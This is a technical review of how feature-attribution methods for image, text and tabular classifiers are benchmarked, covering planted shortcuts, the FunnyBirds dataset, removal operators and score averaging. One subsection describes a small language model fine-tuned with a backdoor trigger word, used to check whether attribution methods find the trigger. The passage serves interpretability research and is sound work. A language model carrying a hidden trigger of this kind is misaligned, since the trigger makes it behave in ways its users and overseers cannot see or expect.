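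Yang and Kim also trained ten scene classifiers, each on a different dataset. The first dataset had a dog in every image of one scene, the second had a dog in every image of two scenes, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests had a dog in every dataset. The dog becomes less useful for identifying the scene as it appears in more scenes, and is no help once it appears in all ten, so its importance should fall from the first classifier to the last.

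Zhou and colleagues object that a scene classifier could rely on the background alone, no matter how well the dog predicts the scene, so low attribution to the dog would be correct. This objection applies to the series of ten networks but not to the first pair, where the scene classifier is already expected to make little use of objects.

In Yang and Kim's measurements, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points in the six networks where dogs appeared in the fewest scenes, so those networks relied on the dog. In the other four, accuracy changed by at most two points. Reliance on the dog therefore seems to have fallen suddenly rather than steadily as dogs appeared in more scenes. Comparing attributions with the measured accuracy drops, as Yang and Kim did, is safer than expecting a steady decline. GradCAM and TCAV matched these drops most closely.

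Zhou and colleagues also point out that removing parts creates out-of-distribution images. This is a serious concern for an object on plain grey, but less so for the dogs, because the image without the dog is an ordinary photograph and nine of the ten networks had seen scenes without dogs during training.

Another test in BAM adds a dog-like pattern to a scene without a dog. Yang and Kim optimised the pattern to leave the network's output almost unchanged, so they expect the region's attribution to stay nearly the same. It rose considerably in over 80% of images with every method except GradCAM and the gradient. But the network can respond to the pattern even if its output stays the same. If f = x₁ + x₂ and the pattern adds 1 to x₁ and subtracts 1 from x₂, both contributions change but the output does not. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so a faithful method could show an increase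 and fail the test.

### Planted shortcuts

Developers often want attributions to reveal shortcuts, such as a word that happens to predict the label in a text classifier's data. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes a protocol and two metrics for testing whether they do. It compares many configurations of the four most popular attribution methods for text. Some configurations that others had dismissed as inferior uncovered shortcuts better than more highly regarded ones. A result for "integrated gradients" or "LIME" may therefore apply only to the settings tested, as it did for LIME's segmentation and Captum's version of DeepLIFT.

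A more recent experiment, in *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026), varies how much a network relies on the shortcut. The paper introduces a method that scores concepts such as "smiling" by finding the image regions that show the concept, hiding them with one of seven fills and recording the change in the classifier's output. In the main test, the reference scores come from blacking out annotated regions and measuring the same change. The method's correlation with these scores was 0.615 for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of celebrities, against 0.319 for TCAV.

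Part of this lead may come from the masking that the method shares with the reference scores. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this and respond with a test that needs no masking. They placed a coloured block at a fixed position in some of the training images, using a different colour for each class. They trained a separate network for each share of images with blocks, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. To measure reliance on the block, they compared each network's accuracy on clean images with its accuracy on a set where blocks were as common as in training. As the gap between the two accuracies widens, a network should depend less on real concepts, so the average size of its concept scores should fall.

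| Method | Correlation, celebrity faces | Correlation, objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Surrogate concept model, ResNet-18 version | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| Surrogate concept model, SigLIP version | 0.66 | −0.63 |

A surrogate concept model is a simpler model, built from concepts, that imitates the network. Hide and Seek was the only method with a strong positive correlation on both datasets, so its advantage does not depend entirely on a masking-based reference. (The paper describes the correlation once as covering four shortcut rates and once as covering eleven, but the significance levels it reports fit eleven.)

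The test is still easy to pass. It averages over all concepts, so a method that ranked them at random would pass if its scores shrank as the network came to rely on the block. It also does not check whether a method can find the block. It evaluates scores for whole concepts, so it provides no direct evidence about heatmaps.

### Triggers in language models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Because the experimenter chooses the trigger, they know which part of the input an attribution should highlight, even for a language model too complex to write by hand. For *XAI-Units*, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to give a fixed response when a prompt contains a trigger word and to reply normally otherwise. They also trained a version that responds more reliably to the trigger but is worse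 at other tasks. The table shows how much of the attribution fell on the trigger, where 1 is ideal.

| Method | Standard version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Blanking one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank the same in both versions, but errors in the methods may not explain their low scores on the standard version. Blanking the trigger directly measures its effect on the output, and even this gave the trigger only 0.078. The standard version probably did not depend on the trigger as cleanly as intended, so the trigger is doubtful ground truth for that version.

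In the more reliable version, blanking single tokens scored perfectly, as expected when a single word decides the response. But if the input contained two triggers and either was enough to produce the response, blanking one would change nothing, so both would score zero.

The 0.669 for Shapley values is harder to interpret. If the output depended only on whether the trigger was present, every sampled order would give the trigger full credit, and even a small sample would score 1. So some of the credit must have gone to words that changed the output in partly blanked prompts. That credit may be accurate, because Shapley values also include cases in which the trigger is absent, and the model is then supposed to respond to the other words. The key describes only what matters while the trigger is present.

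### Removing a feature or swapping it

Researchers can confirm that a model relies on a trigger without using blank tokens, because a prompt without the trigger word is an ordinary prompt. Images without the coloured blocks are also ordinary inputs at intermediate rates, because the network has trained on images with and without them. At a rate of 100%, every training image had a block, so a clean image is unfamiliar to the network, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

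An experimenter can avoid having to define what counts as an absent block by replacing one block with another. Suppose a network outputs "cat" unless a blue block is present, and all cats in its training data have red blocks. Removing the red block from a cat picture doesn't change the output, so a removal check finds no reliance on it. Replacing it with a blue block changes the output to "dog", which shows that the network uses that position.

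A swap supports a narrower conclusion than a removal, since it shows only that the output depends on which of two values is present. It does not measure how much either value contributes compared with having no block, which may be what an attribution method with a black baseline estimates. The swapped image can also be unlike the training data, which contains no cats with blue blocks. Random label reassignment solves this problem, since the training data then includes cats and dogs with both colours.

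## Tests in which removing a part leaves a normal input

A photograph with a black square on it is not an ordinary input, whereas a prompt without its trigger word is. Experimenters can reduce this out-of-distribution problem by using computer-generated scenes and rendering them again without one of their objects, or by keeping real photographs and training the network on masked copies as well. With either method, they still have to decide which removals' effects an attribution should predict.

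### FunnyBirds

In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth generated images of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has the same plain body and five parts: beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. They designed 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 6 types of wings and 9 tails. These allow 2,592 combinations, from which they drew the 50 species at random. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects. To remove a beak, they rendered the same scene without it, so the image shows whatever was behind the beak.

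If the network were trained only on complete birds, a bird without a beak would still be an unfamiliar input, so the training set also includes birds with missing parts. When such a bird fits several species, its label divides the probability equally among them. For example, if a bird without its tail fits two species, the network learns to give each a probability of one half.

Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution inside each part and grade the result on completeness, correctness and contrastivity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Completeness concerns which parts an attribution marks as important, meaning those whose share of the total exceeds a threshold. It combines four checks:

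- The synthetic data check compares the marked parts with the sets of parts that are sufficient to identify the species, and uses the set that fits best.
- The preservation check keeps only the marked parts. The prediction should stay the same.
- The deletion check removes the marked parts. The prediction should change.
- The distractibility check removes each part and background object separately. If the class score falls by less than 5%, that item is unimportant, and an attribution loses marks for including it.

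The completeness score averages the first three checks and then averages the result with the fourth.

Correctness measures whether an attribution ranks the parts by their effect on the class score. The researchers remove one part at a time, record how much the class score falls, and compute the rank correlation ρ between these drops and the attributions. The correctness score is ½ + ½ρ, averaged over the test images, so a random ranking gets about 0.5.

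The contrastivity test uses two other species. Each shares two parts with the bird in the image, and the two pairs of parts don't overlap. When a method explains the score for one of these species, it should give the parts shared with that species more attribution than when it explains the score for the other. A method that gives the same heatmap for every class gets 0.

The table shows the mean of the three scores for six methods on three networks.

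| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| GradCAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

LIME's maps only mark regions as important or not, so they don't rank the parts meaningfully. Its low scores therefore do not mean that it picked the wrong parts, and its completeness was similar to that of integrated gradients. BagNet had the highest score, 0.90. This network classifies small patches of the image and combines the results, which gives it a built-in heatmap.

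Correctness was the weak point of every method. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, a later paper by the same researchers (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), reports separate correctness scores of 0.587 for integrated gradients, 0.576 for RISE, 0.555 for GradCAM and 0.517 for the gradient. The best of these corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.17.

The attributions explain the same network that the test examines, but training on incomplete birds may have changed what that network relies on. A network trained only on complete birds might identify most species from the wings and tail alone, whereas this one had to learn to identify birds that lacked those parts.

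### An answer key made by occlusion

Rendering solves the problem of what to put in the gap. It does not make the answer key independent of attribution methods, because the correctness key for part j is

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The key is an occlusion score with the renderer as the removal operator, so an occlusion method that also used the renderer would reproduce it exactly on any network. Shapley values computed with the renderer would also match the key if the network were additive, but they can differ from it when parts interact.

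Suppose the output is 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present and 0 otherwise, and both are present. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so the key gives both a score of 0. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. The first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½. Each answer is correct under its own definition of importance.

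We can see how this affects a method's score by adding a third feature. Suppose the output is 4 if feature 1 or 2 is present, plus 1 if feature 3 is present.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two rankings are opposite, with a rank correlation of −1, so exact Shapley values would get a correctness score of 0, worse than random numbers. A deletion test that removes the most relevant features first scores the Shapley values better, because their order leaves outputs of 5, 1 and 0, a total of 6, while the order from single removals leaves 4, 4 and 0, a total of 8.

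Redundancy of this kind is probably common in FunnyBirds. Each combination of parts has 3 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 8 = 21 neighbours that differ from it in one part. If 50 species are drawn at random, the chance that a given species has no neighbour among the other 49 is about (1 − 21/2591)⁴⁹, or 0.67. For about two-thirds of species, therefore, any four visible parts are enough to identify the bird, and a network that had learned the labels perfectly would classify it with the same certainty after any single removal. The class score in the key is the network's output before conversion to probabilities, so it can still fall, but the labels do not determine by how much.

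The completeness checks can contradict each other when two features are redundant. An attribution that marks both features passes the deletion check, because removing both changes the prediction, but it scores lower on distractibility because removing either one alone has no effect.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time treats the network as if it processed each part separately. They reply that an attribution map also gives each part its own number, and that any explanation simpler than the network has to leave something out. This justifies using occlusion as one possible reference, but not treating disagreement with it as an error. Interactions between parts may also help explain BagNet's success. BagNet combines evidence from separate patches, so it should have fewer interactions between distant parts, and different definitions of importance should agree more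 closely. A low score on another network may reflect its interactions as well as a poor attribution.

FunnyBirds could provide a second set of reference scores with little extra computation. Five parts have only 32 subsets, so an experimenter could render all of them and compute exact Shapley values for the parts. Scoring every method against both sets would show how much its result depends on computing the reference scores by removing one part at a time.

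### Silhouettes, curves and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds key to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three species that were indistinguishable without colour. In this version, removing a part sets its pixels to zero. For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded each point's distance from the centre, which gave curves of up to 1,251 readings. To remove a part from a series, they removed it from the image and traced the outline again.

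Their tables have three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of sines exceeds 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

Here an intervention does not remove a feature but lowers it by one step.

They evaluated nine methods, counting two variants of T-SHAP (a Shapley method for time series) separately. The table shows the similarity between attribution and key, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means they did not use the method on that kind of data.

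| Method | Silhouettes | Curves | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |

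The gradient scores almost perfectly on tables because of how the key is defined. Lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the derivative, so the key is practically the gradient itself. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and kernel SHAP all compared the features with zero instead of with a slightly lower value.

The two questions can have very different answers. Take x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2. Compared with zero, feature 1 adds 0.5 to the weighted sum and feature 2 adds about 0.08. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering feature 1 by one step changes the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering feature 2 by one step changes it by 0.0037. If a network had learned this sum, feature 2 would be about 60 times as important as feature 1 in the key.

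On silhouettes, the same four methods filled removed areas with zeros, as the key did, but none came close to matching it perfectly. Sharing a fill value is evidently not enough when the key uses bird parts and a method divides the image into pixels or automatically chosen regions. The ranking of methods also depends on the score. LIME had the lowest similarity to the key but scored highest, at 0.932, on a measure of how well an attribution separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, where chance is 0.5. The three methods with the highest similarity scored between 0.500 and 0.555 on that measure.

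The results for curves are harder to interpret because removing a tail shortens the outline and moves later readings to earlier positions, which may partly explain the change in output. Kernel SHAP failed almost completely, perhaps because it treated every reading as a separate feature. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.63, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues rightly argue that this does not invalidate a key that describes the model's own behaviour. In all three settings, the attributions and the key describe the same model.

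### Making masks familiar in real photographs

An experimenter cannot render a photograph again without one of its objects, but can train a classifier on images with gaps. For their in-domain single-deletion score, Hesse and colleagues divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune an ImageNet classifier for 30 epochs, replacing one random patch with zeros in half of the training images. They then delete each patch in turn and compute the rank correlation between the patches' attributions and the resulting drops in the class score. The test images therefore have the same kinds of gaps as the training images. Because the gaps are placed at random, their position is unrelated to the class.

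The table compares these correlations for a ResNet-50 with those from the same test without fine-tuning.

| Method | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE, zeros | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Gradient | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.056 | 0.070 |

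Fine-tuning moved integrated gradients with a random baseline ahead of GradCAM, but the rankings stayed similar (rank correlation 0.89). BagNet again scored far higher than the rest, at 0.797. The answer key is still an occlusion score, so the OR example also applies here.

Attribution methods gained no consistent advantage from using the same fill as the test. The test replaces deleted patches with zeros, but integrated gradients did better with random baseline values than with zeros. RISE did better with zeros, scoring 0.131 against 0.065 with random values. When the researchers repeated both the fine-tuning and the test with random or blurred patches, the ranking of the methods hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking from zeros). This is encouraging, but the comparison does not include the original network, so the stability may come from deleting only one patch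 in 16 and not from the fine-tuning. A high correlation over some twenty methods can also hide reversals between methods with similar scores.

Deleting one patch and deleting many can rank attributions differently. Taking absolute values lowered the score of integrated gradients with a random baseline from 0.255 to 0.125 on the single-patch test, but raised it from 0.198 to 0.273 on a cumulative deletion test. When the researchers recomputed the attributions after every step of the cumulative test, the signed versions of integrated gradients did best on that test also. The rankings may have differed because an attribution computed for the complete image no longer applies once most of the image is gone.

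The fine-tuned ResNet-50 is similar but not identical to the original model, which is the one to be explained. On complete images, its accuracy was 76.9%, against 76.1% before fine-tuning, and its GradCAM heatmaps were similar to the original's. The probability it gave to the correct class on these images differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. On images that lacked their most damaging patch, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42% to 54%, so the two networks differ most on the kind of image that determines the score.

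### Scoring attributions on a different network

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) compute attributions for the original network but score them on a copy fine-tuned on randomly masked inputs. The test removes a random selection of the highest-ranked features and records how often the copy's answer becomes wrong. A cap keeps the number of removed features within the range used in fine-tuning. For example, suppose an input has 100 features and fine-tuning removed at most 10. If the attribution selects 40 features and the plan is to remove half, the test removes 10 instead of 20.

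Zheng and colleagues checked the test by adding increasing amounts of noise to an attribution, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, F-Fidelity's ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the correct one when it removed the most relevant features. An ordinary removal test had a correlation of −0.81, so it generally ranked noisier heatmaps higher. This is probably because noise scatters the removed pixels across the image, and scattered gaps disturb a network more than one compact gap. For text classifiers, the ordinary test already ranked the attributions almost perfectly, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it in such cases.

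However, detecting added noise is easier than comparing two methods that define importance differently. The cap also limits how many features are missing, but not which ones. Fine-tuning removes features at random, whereas the test removes those that the attribution ranks highest, so the masked inputs may still be somewhat unfamiliar to the model.

More fundamentally, the copy may not rely on the same features as the original. Suppose two features always agree and the original network uses only the first. Random masking sometimes hides the first feature, so the copy learns to use the second as a substitute and computes the OR of the two. Removing the first feature then no longer changes the copy's answer, so the test doesn't reward an attribution that correctly gives that feature all the credit. The same could happen in Hesse and colleagues' fine-tuning, but they compute the attributions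 on the fine-tuned network, so the attributions and the key at least describe the same model.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ordinary images together with masked images, adversarial images (which contain small changes designed to mislead the network) or both. They also trained some of the networks with focal loss, which discourages overconfidence. They then measured how consistently 12 attribution methods were ranked from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

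Training with masked images and focal loss raised alpha by an average of 0.07 across five datasets and eight scores, but the effect varied widely. On photographs of cars, one score's alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 and another's fell from 0.53 to 0.42. Agreement can also increase without an increase in faithfulness. In a deletion test with black patches on bird photographs, RISE ranked first among four perturbation methods for about 60% of images with ordinary training and for over 80% with the modified training. RISE also masks with black, so the rankings may have become more consistent by favouring a method that matches the test.

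These networks differ more from the original than Hesse and colleagues' fine-tuned ones do. On the bird photographs, accuracy on complete images fell from 76.6% to 73.9%, and Gomez and Mouchère did not check whether the networks still relied on the same features. They also used a rough heatmap of each image to place the training masks, so the shape of a mask could give information about the class.

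Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network on what is left, and treats a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of a better attribution. Each combination of attribution method and removal level needs its own network. If the original network used only one of two redundant features, the new one can switch to the other without losing accuracy, so ROAR measures what information remains in the data, not what the original model relied on. The masks can also reveal the class. If an attribution outlines a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole from which the new network may recognise the species. In Zheng and colleagues' GradCAM experiment on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the noisy heatmaps in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, with a correlation of −0.99.

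## Averaging deletion scores over several removal operators

Fine-tuning a network on masked images changes the network that the attributions should explain. Researchers can instead keep the network fixed, repeat the deletion test with several removal operators, and average the scores. An attribution method that uses the same operator as one of the tests then has an advantage only on that test, so the advantage should count for less in the average.

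With K operators, each attribution method gets K deletion scores. A researcher can average these scores, average the method's ranks across operators, or keep its worst score. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) average each of their main scores over three fills: black, the uniform grey of ImageNet's mean colour, and a blurred copy of the image.

### The mean score has a removal operator of its own

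Take a fixed removal order and let R_j be the set of features that remain after j removals. With operator k and its value function v_k, the deletion score is

D_k = (1/d) [ v_k(R_1) + v_k(R_2) + … + v_k(R_d) ]

The attribution alone determines the order, so the sets R_j are the same for every operator. The mean over the operators is therefore

(1/K) Σ_k D_k = (1/d) [ v̄(R_1) + v̄(R_2) + … + v̄(R_d) ]

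where v̄(S) = (1/K) Σ_k v_k(S). The right-hand side is an ordinary deletion score for the value function v̄. This value function belongs to a single random operator, which picks one of the K fills at random and uses it for all the missing features. Averaging K deletion tests thus amounts to running one test with a mixed operator. If an attribution method uses the same mixture, the method and the test match again.

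Such a method is easy to build. The formulas for occlusion and Shapley values only add, subtract and weight values of v, so their scores under v̄ are the averages of their scores under the K separate operators. A developer can compute one heatmap per operator and average them, as long as they aren't rescaled first. This takes K times as much computation as using one operator.

This identity holds for any model, including a deep network with interactions, but it does not guarantee that the matching method scores best. The matching method does score best on linear and other additive models, for the same reason as with a single baseline. The best order ranks features by the average of their K drops, and occlusion with the mixture returns exactly these averages. The best-order result for a single baseline also covered logistic regression, but it does not extend to several baselines in general,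 because an average of several logistic curves is usually not an increasing function of one sum.

### The three-feature example with both baselines

In the linear example with weights (2, 1, 3) and input (3, 4, 1), order A was best for the zero baseline and order B for the baseline (2.5, 0, 0). Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 6 under the first baseline and by 1 under the second, an average of 3.5. Under both baselines, removing feature 2 lowers it by 4 and removing feature 3 lowers it by 3. The best order for the mean score is therefore order C (2, 1, 3).

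| Removal order | Zero baseline | Baseline (2.5, 0, 0) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 2, 3 (occlusion with zeros) | 10 (matched) | 25 | 17.5 |
| B: 2, 3, 1 (occlusion with 2.5, 0, 0) | 15 | 20 (matched) | 17.5 |
| C: 2, 1, 3 (occlusion with both) | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| 3, 1, 2 (gradient) | 14 | 24 | 19 |

The mean cancels the advantages of A and B, which now tie. Order C beats both, although it is not the best on either test. C is the correct ranking for the averaged baseline (1.25, 0, 0), which is what the mean score measures. It is therefore the better order for judging how much features matter on average over the two baselines. As before, this does not show that occlusion is more faithful than the gradient.

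Replacing the two baselines with their average works only because the model is linear. In a network, the average output over a black fill and a white fill generally differs from the output for a grey fill, so a developer who wants to match the mean score has to average outputs, not images. To measure how much this would help on a real network, one could extend the four-by-four experiment by Blücher and colleagues with a row for Shapley values computed with all four operators and a column for the mean of the four tests.

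### Training an attribution method on the test

Schinagl and colleagues go further than matching an operator. They train a second network to produce heatmaps, using the deletion and insertion scores themselves as the training objective. Sorting pixels by importance has no useful gradient, so they replace the sort with a smooth approximation. They evaluate the heatmaps on 50,000 ImageNet images, using a vision transformer as the classifier.

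For the predicted class, the method had a mean deletion score of 0.138 (lower is better) and a mean insertion score of 0.611 (higher is better). Its closest competitor, TIS, which removes sets of tokens from the transformer, had 0.142 and 0.638. An optional refinement, which adjusts the heatmap network for three steps on each test image using the same objective, improved the method's scores to 0.122 and 0.649, both better than any competitor's.

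Averaging over three fills offers little protection here. If the training used the same fills, the method has optimised the quantity that the evaluation reports, and the refinement does so on the test image. The result still indicates how low a deletion score can go. Optimisation also does not guarantee a good score. MDA, another method in the comparison, searches for the best removal order separately for each image, yet it scored 0.156 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion.

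Schinagl and colleagues address the concern with additional tests. One is ROAD (remove and debias), which is still a removal test but fills each missing pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus noise. Another compares the heatmaps with outlines of the objects, which measures plausibility. Neither can replace a test with a planted feature that the classifier has been shown to rely on.

### Rescaling the scores

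A mean of raw scores gives the most weight to the operators under which the methods differ most. Suppose the second test moves each feature only a tenth of the way towards (2.5, 0, 0), as a weak blur might. The drops shrink to (0.1, 0.4, 0.3). Order A scores 37.6 on this test and order B scores 37.1, so B leads by 0.5 instead of 5. Averaging this test with the zero-baseline test gives A 23.8 and B 26.05. A wins easily because the two orders' scores differ so little under the weak operator.

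Rescaling corrects this. The researcher subtracts a constant a_k from the scores under each operator k and divides by another constant c_k, such as the gap between the best and worst scores under that operator. In the example, A and B tie again. But apart from a constant, the mean of the rescaled scores is still a deletion score, whose value function weights each operator k in proportion to 1/c_k. A method that mixes the operators in these proportions matches this value function.

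If c_k depends on the best and worst methods in the comparison, adding a poor method changes the weights and can change how the others rank. A constant that depends only on the network and the image, such as the drop in output when every feature is missing, avoids this.

The worst score needs rescaling even more than the mean does. In the three-feature example, every order scores worse with the baseline (2.5, 0, 0) because that baseline leaves a higher output. Taking the worst raw score would therefore ignore the zero-baseline test and rank B first. If the researcher first subtracts the best possible score on each test, the worst excess is 5 for A and B, 4 for the gradient and 2 for C. This penalises a method that does well on its own operator and badly on others, but the mixture still scores best.

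### Averaging ranks

Ranks ignore the size of the differences, so no operator dominates because of its scale, and the identity no longer applies. However, the result then depends on which methods are compared. Among A, B and C alone, each order has an average rank of 2. Adding the gradient breaks this tie, even though it ranks below C on both tests. It comes third on each, which moves A and B from third to fourth on their worse test and raises their average rank to 2.5, while C stays at 2. Ranks also treat a lead of 0.001 like a lead of 0.1, so noise can determine them when several methods have similar scores.

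Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, propose averaging ranks to guard against researchers choosing test settings that suit a method they favour. They compared layer-wise relevance propagation, the gradient and kernel SHAP on three sets of small greyscale images and on ImageNet. They used 18 settings, which combined three fills (two kinds of random noise and a blur), three block sizes, and attributions with or without normalisation.

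Changing the fill alone was enough to change the winner on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (lower is better):

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then searched all 18 combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen method. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first. They also report large improvements for single methods, such as a fall in the score from 25.20 to 7.86 for relevance propagation on MNIST. Part of this improvement is probably an artefact, because their scores appear to add up the outputs without dividing by the number of steps. Doubling the block size would then roughly halve the score even if the attribution were no better.

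On ImageNet, the gradient stayed first whichever method the search was set to favour, and Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that there was less room for manipulation. Their average ranks suggest otherwise, because the gradient had the worst average rank of the three and so must have lost under many of the settings. The search may have missed those settings because it compared the chosen method's score with the sum of the other two, which also grows when all the scores rise together.

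The summary measure, Mean Resilience Rank, gives the best method under each setting a rank of 0, divides the ranks by the number of methods and averages them over the settings. With three methods, scores can range from 0 to 0.67, and a method that did no better or worse than the others would average 0.33. Across all datasets, relevance propagation scored 0.29, kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. Relevance propagation leads kernel SHAP by about 0.06 of one place, far less than the variation between settings. The gradient won under the default settings on three of the four datasets but had the worst average rank on all four, so averaging did prevent one misleading conclusion.

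Averaging does not prevent manipulation if researchers can choose what to average. Picard and colleagues used eleven fills, which give 2,047 possible sets to average. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set of settings could make the problem worse. Averaging works best as a defence when researchers fix the set before they see any results, or adopt one that others have already used.

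### Similar operators count as several votes

Any average over operators depends on how many of them are similar. In the three-feature example, including the zero baseline twice lowers the average baseline for feature 1 to 0.83. Order A then ranks first with a mean of 15, against 15.3 for C and 16.7 for B. If (2.5, 0, 0) is included twice instead, B ranks first with 18.3, against 18.7 for C and 20 for A.

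Real lists of operators contain near-duplicates too. Two of the three fills in *Learn to Rank* are constant colours, and two of the three in Wickstrøm and colleagues' study are noise. Averaging ranks instead of scores does not help, because a duplicated operator contributes the same ranking twice.

One remedy is to group the operators into families and average within each family, then across families. Picard and colleagues sort their fills into four groups: noise, single values, local changes such as shuffled pixels, and fills that alter the image's frequency spectrum. But similar-looking fills may affect a model differently. On a linear model, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero has the same average effect as filling with zeros, whereas uniform noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as filling with ½. Grouped by effect, the two kinds of noise would belong in different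 families, with the normal noise in the same family as the zeros. Researchers can test a grouping by checking which operators produce similar network outputs for the same images and masks.

### Leaving out a method's own operator

A more direct remedy is to score each method only with operators that it does not use. This removes the exact match, but the methods are then scored on different tests. In the three-feature example, A keeps only its 25 on the second test, B keeps only its 15 on the first, and order C has no test left. The scores of A and B are not comparable, because outputs are higher on the second test for every order. Both exceed the best possible score on their test by 5. The gradient uses no operator, so it keeps both tests and has an excess of 4 on each. It now beats A and B, even though each of them was exactly right for its own baseline.

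Exclusion can thus turn an advantage into a handicap. It also requires deciding how to treat methods that use a baseline but mask nothing. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline and gradient times input both tie with zero-filled occlusion on a linear model, so a consistent rule would exclude the zero-filled test for them as well.

Even after the exclusion, some of the remaining tests nearly match the fill used to compute the attributions. In the experiment by Blücher and colleagues, Shapley values computed with training images nearly match two of the three remaining tests, mean colour and histogram. Their average shortfall on the remaining tests is 0.016, compared with 0.044 to 0.051 for the other three sets of Shapley values. Training images may be the most robust of the four fills. But they fell short by 0.048 on cv2 inpainting, the one test without a near match, so a selection with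 more operators like it would make them look worse.

A fairer version scores every method with one operator that none of them uses, as Blücher and colleagues did with a diffusion model. Some methods' own operators may still resemble this one more than others do.

### Averaging over models and datasets

Researchers can also average over networks and datasets, but this does not address the choice of removal operator. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Meta-Rank, which ranks eight attribution methods on 13 combinations of a convolutional network and a dataset. Each combination is tested in both removal orders, giving 26 rankings.

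The rankings often differed. The rank correlation exceeded 0.8 in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks on the same dataset, and in 5 of 18 between datasets with the same network. Rankings were much more stable across training stages of the same network. When Duan and colleagues switched to ROAD's fill in four of the cases, no correlation between cases exceeded 0.8, so a better fill does not make results from one network valid for another.

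Meta-Rank combines the rankings by comparing methods in pairs. If method p beats method q in a share P of the cases, the difference between their final scores should equal log(P / (1 − P)). For example, a method that beats another in 20 of 26 cases should lead it by log(20/6), or about 1.2. Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight scores, so the scores can generally fit them only approximately. A method that beat another in every case would need an infinite lead unless the researcher adjusted the formula.

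| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The lead of gradient times input corresponds to beating integrated gradients in about 56% of the cases and the gradient in about 91%.

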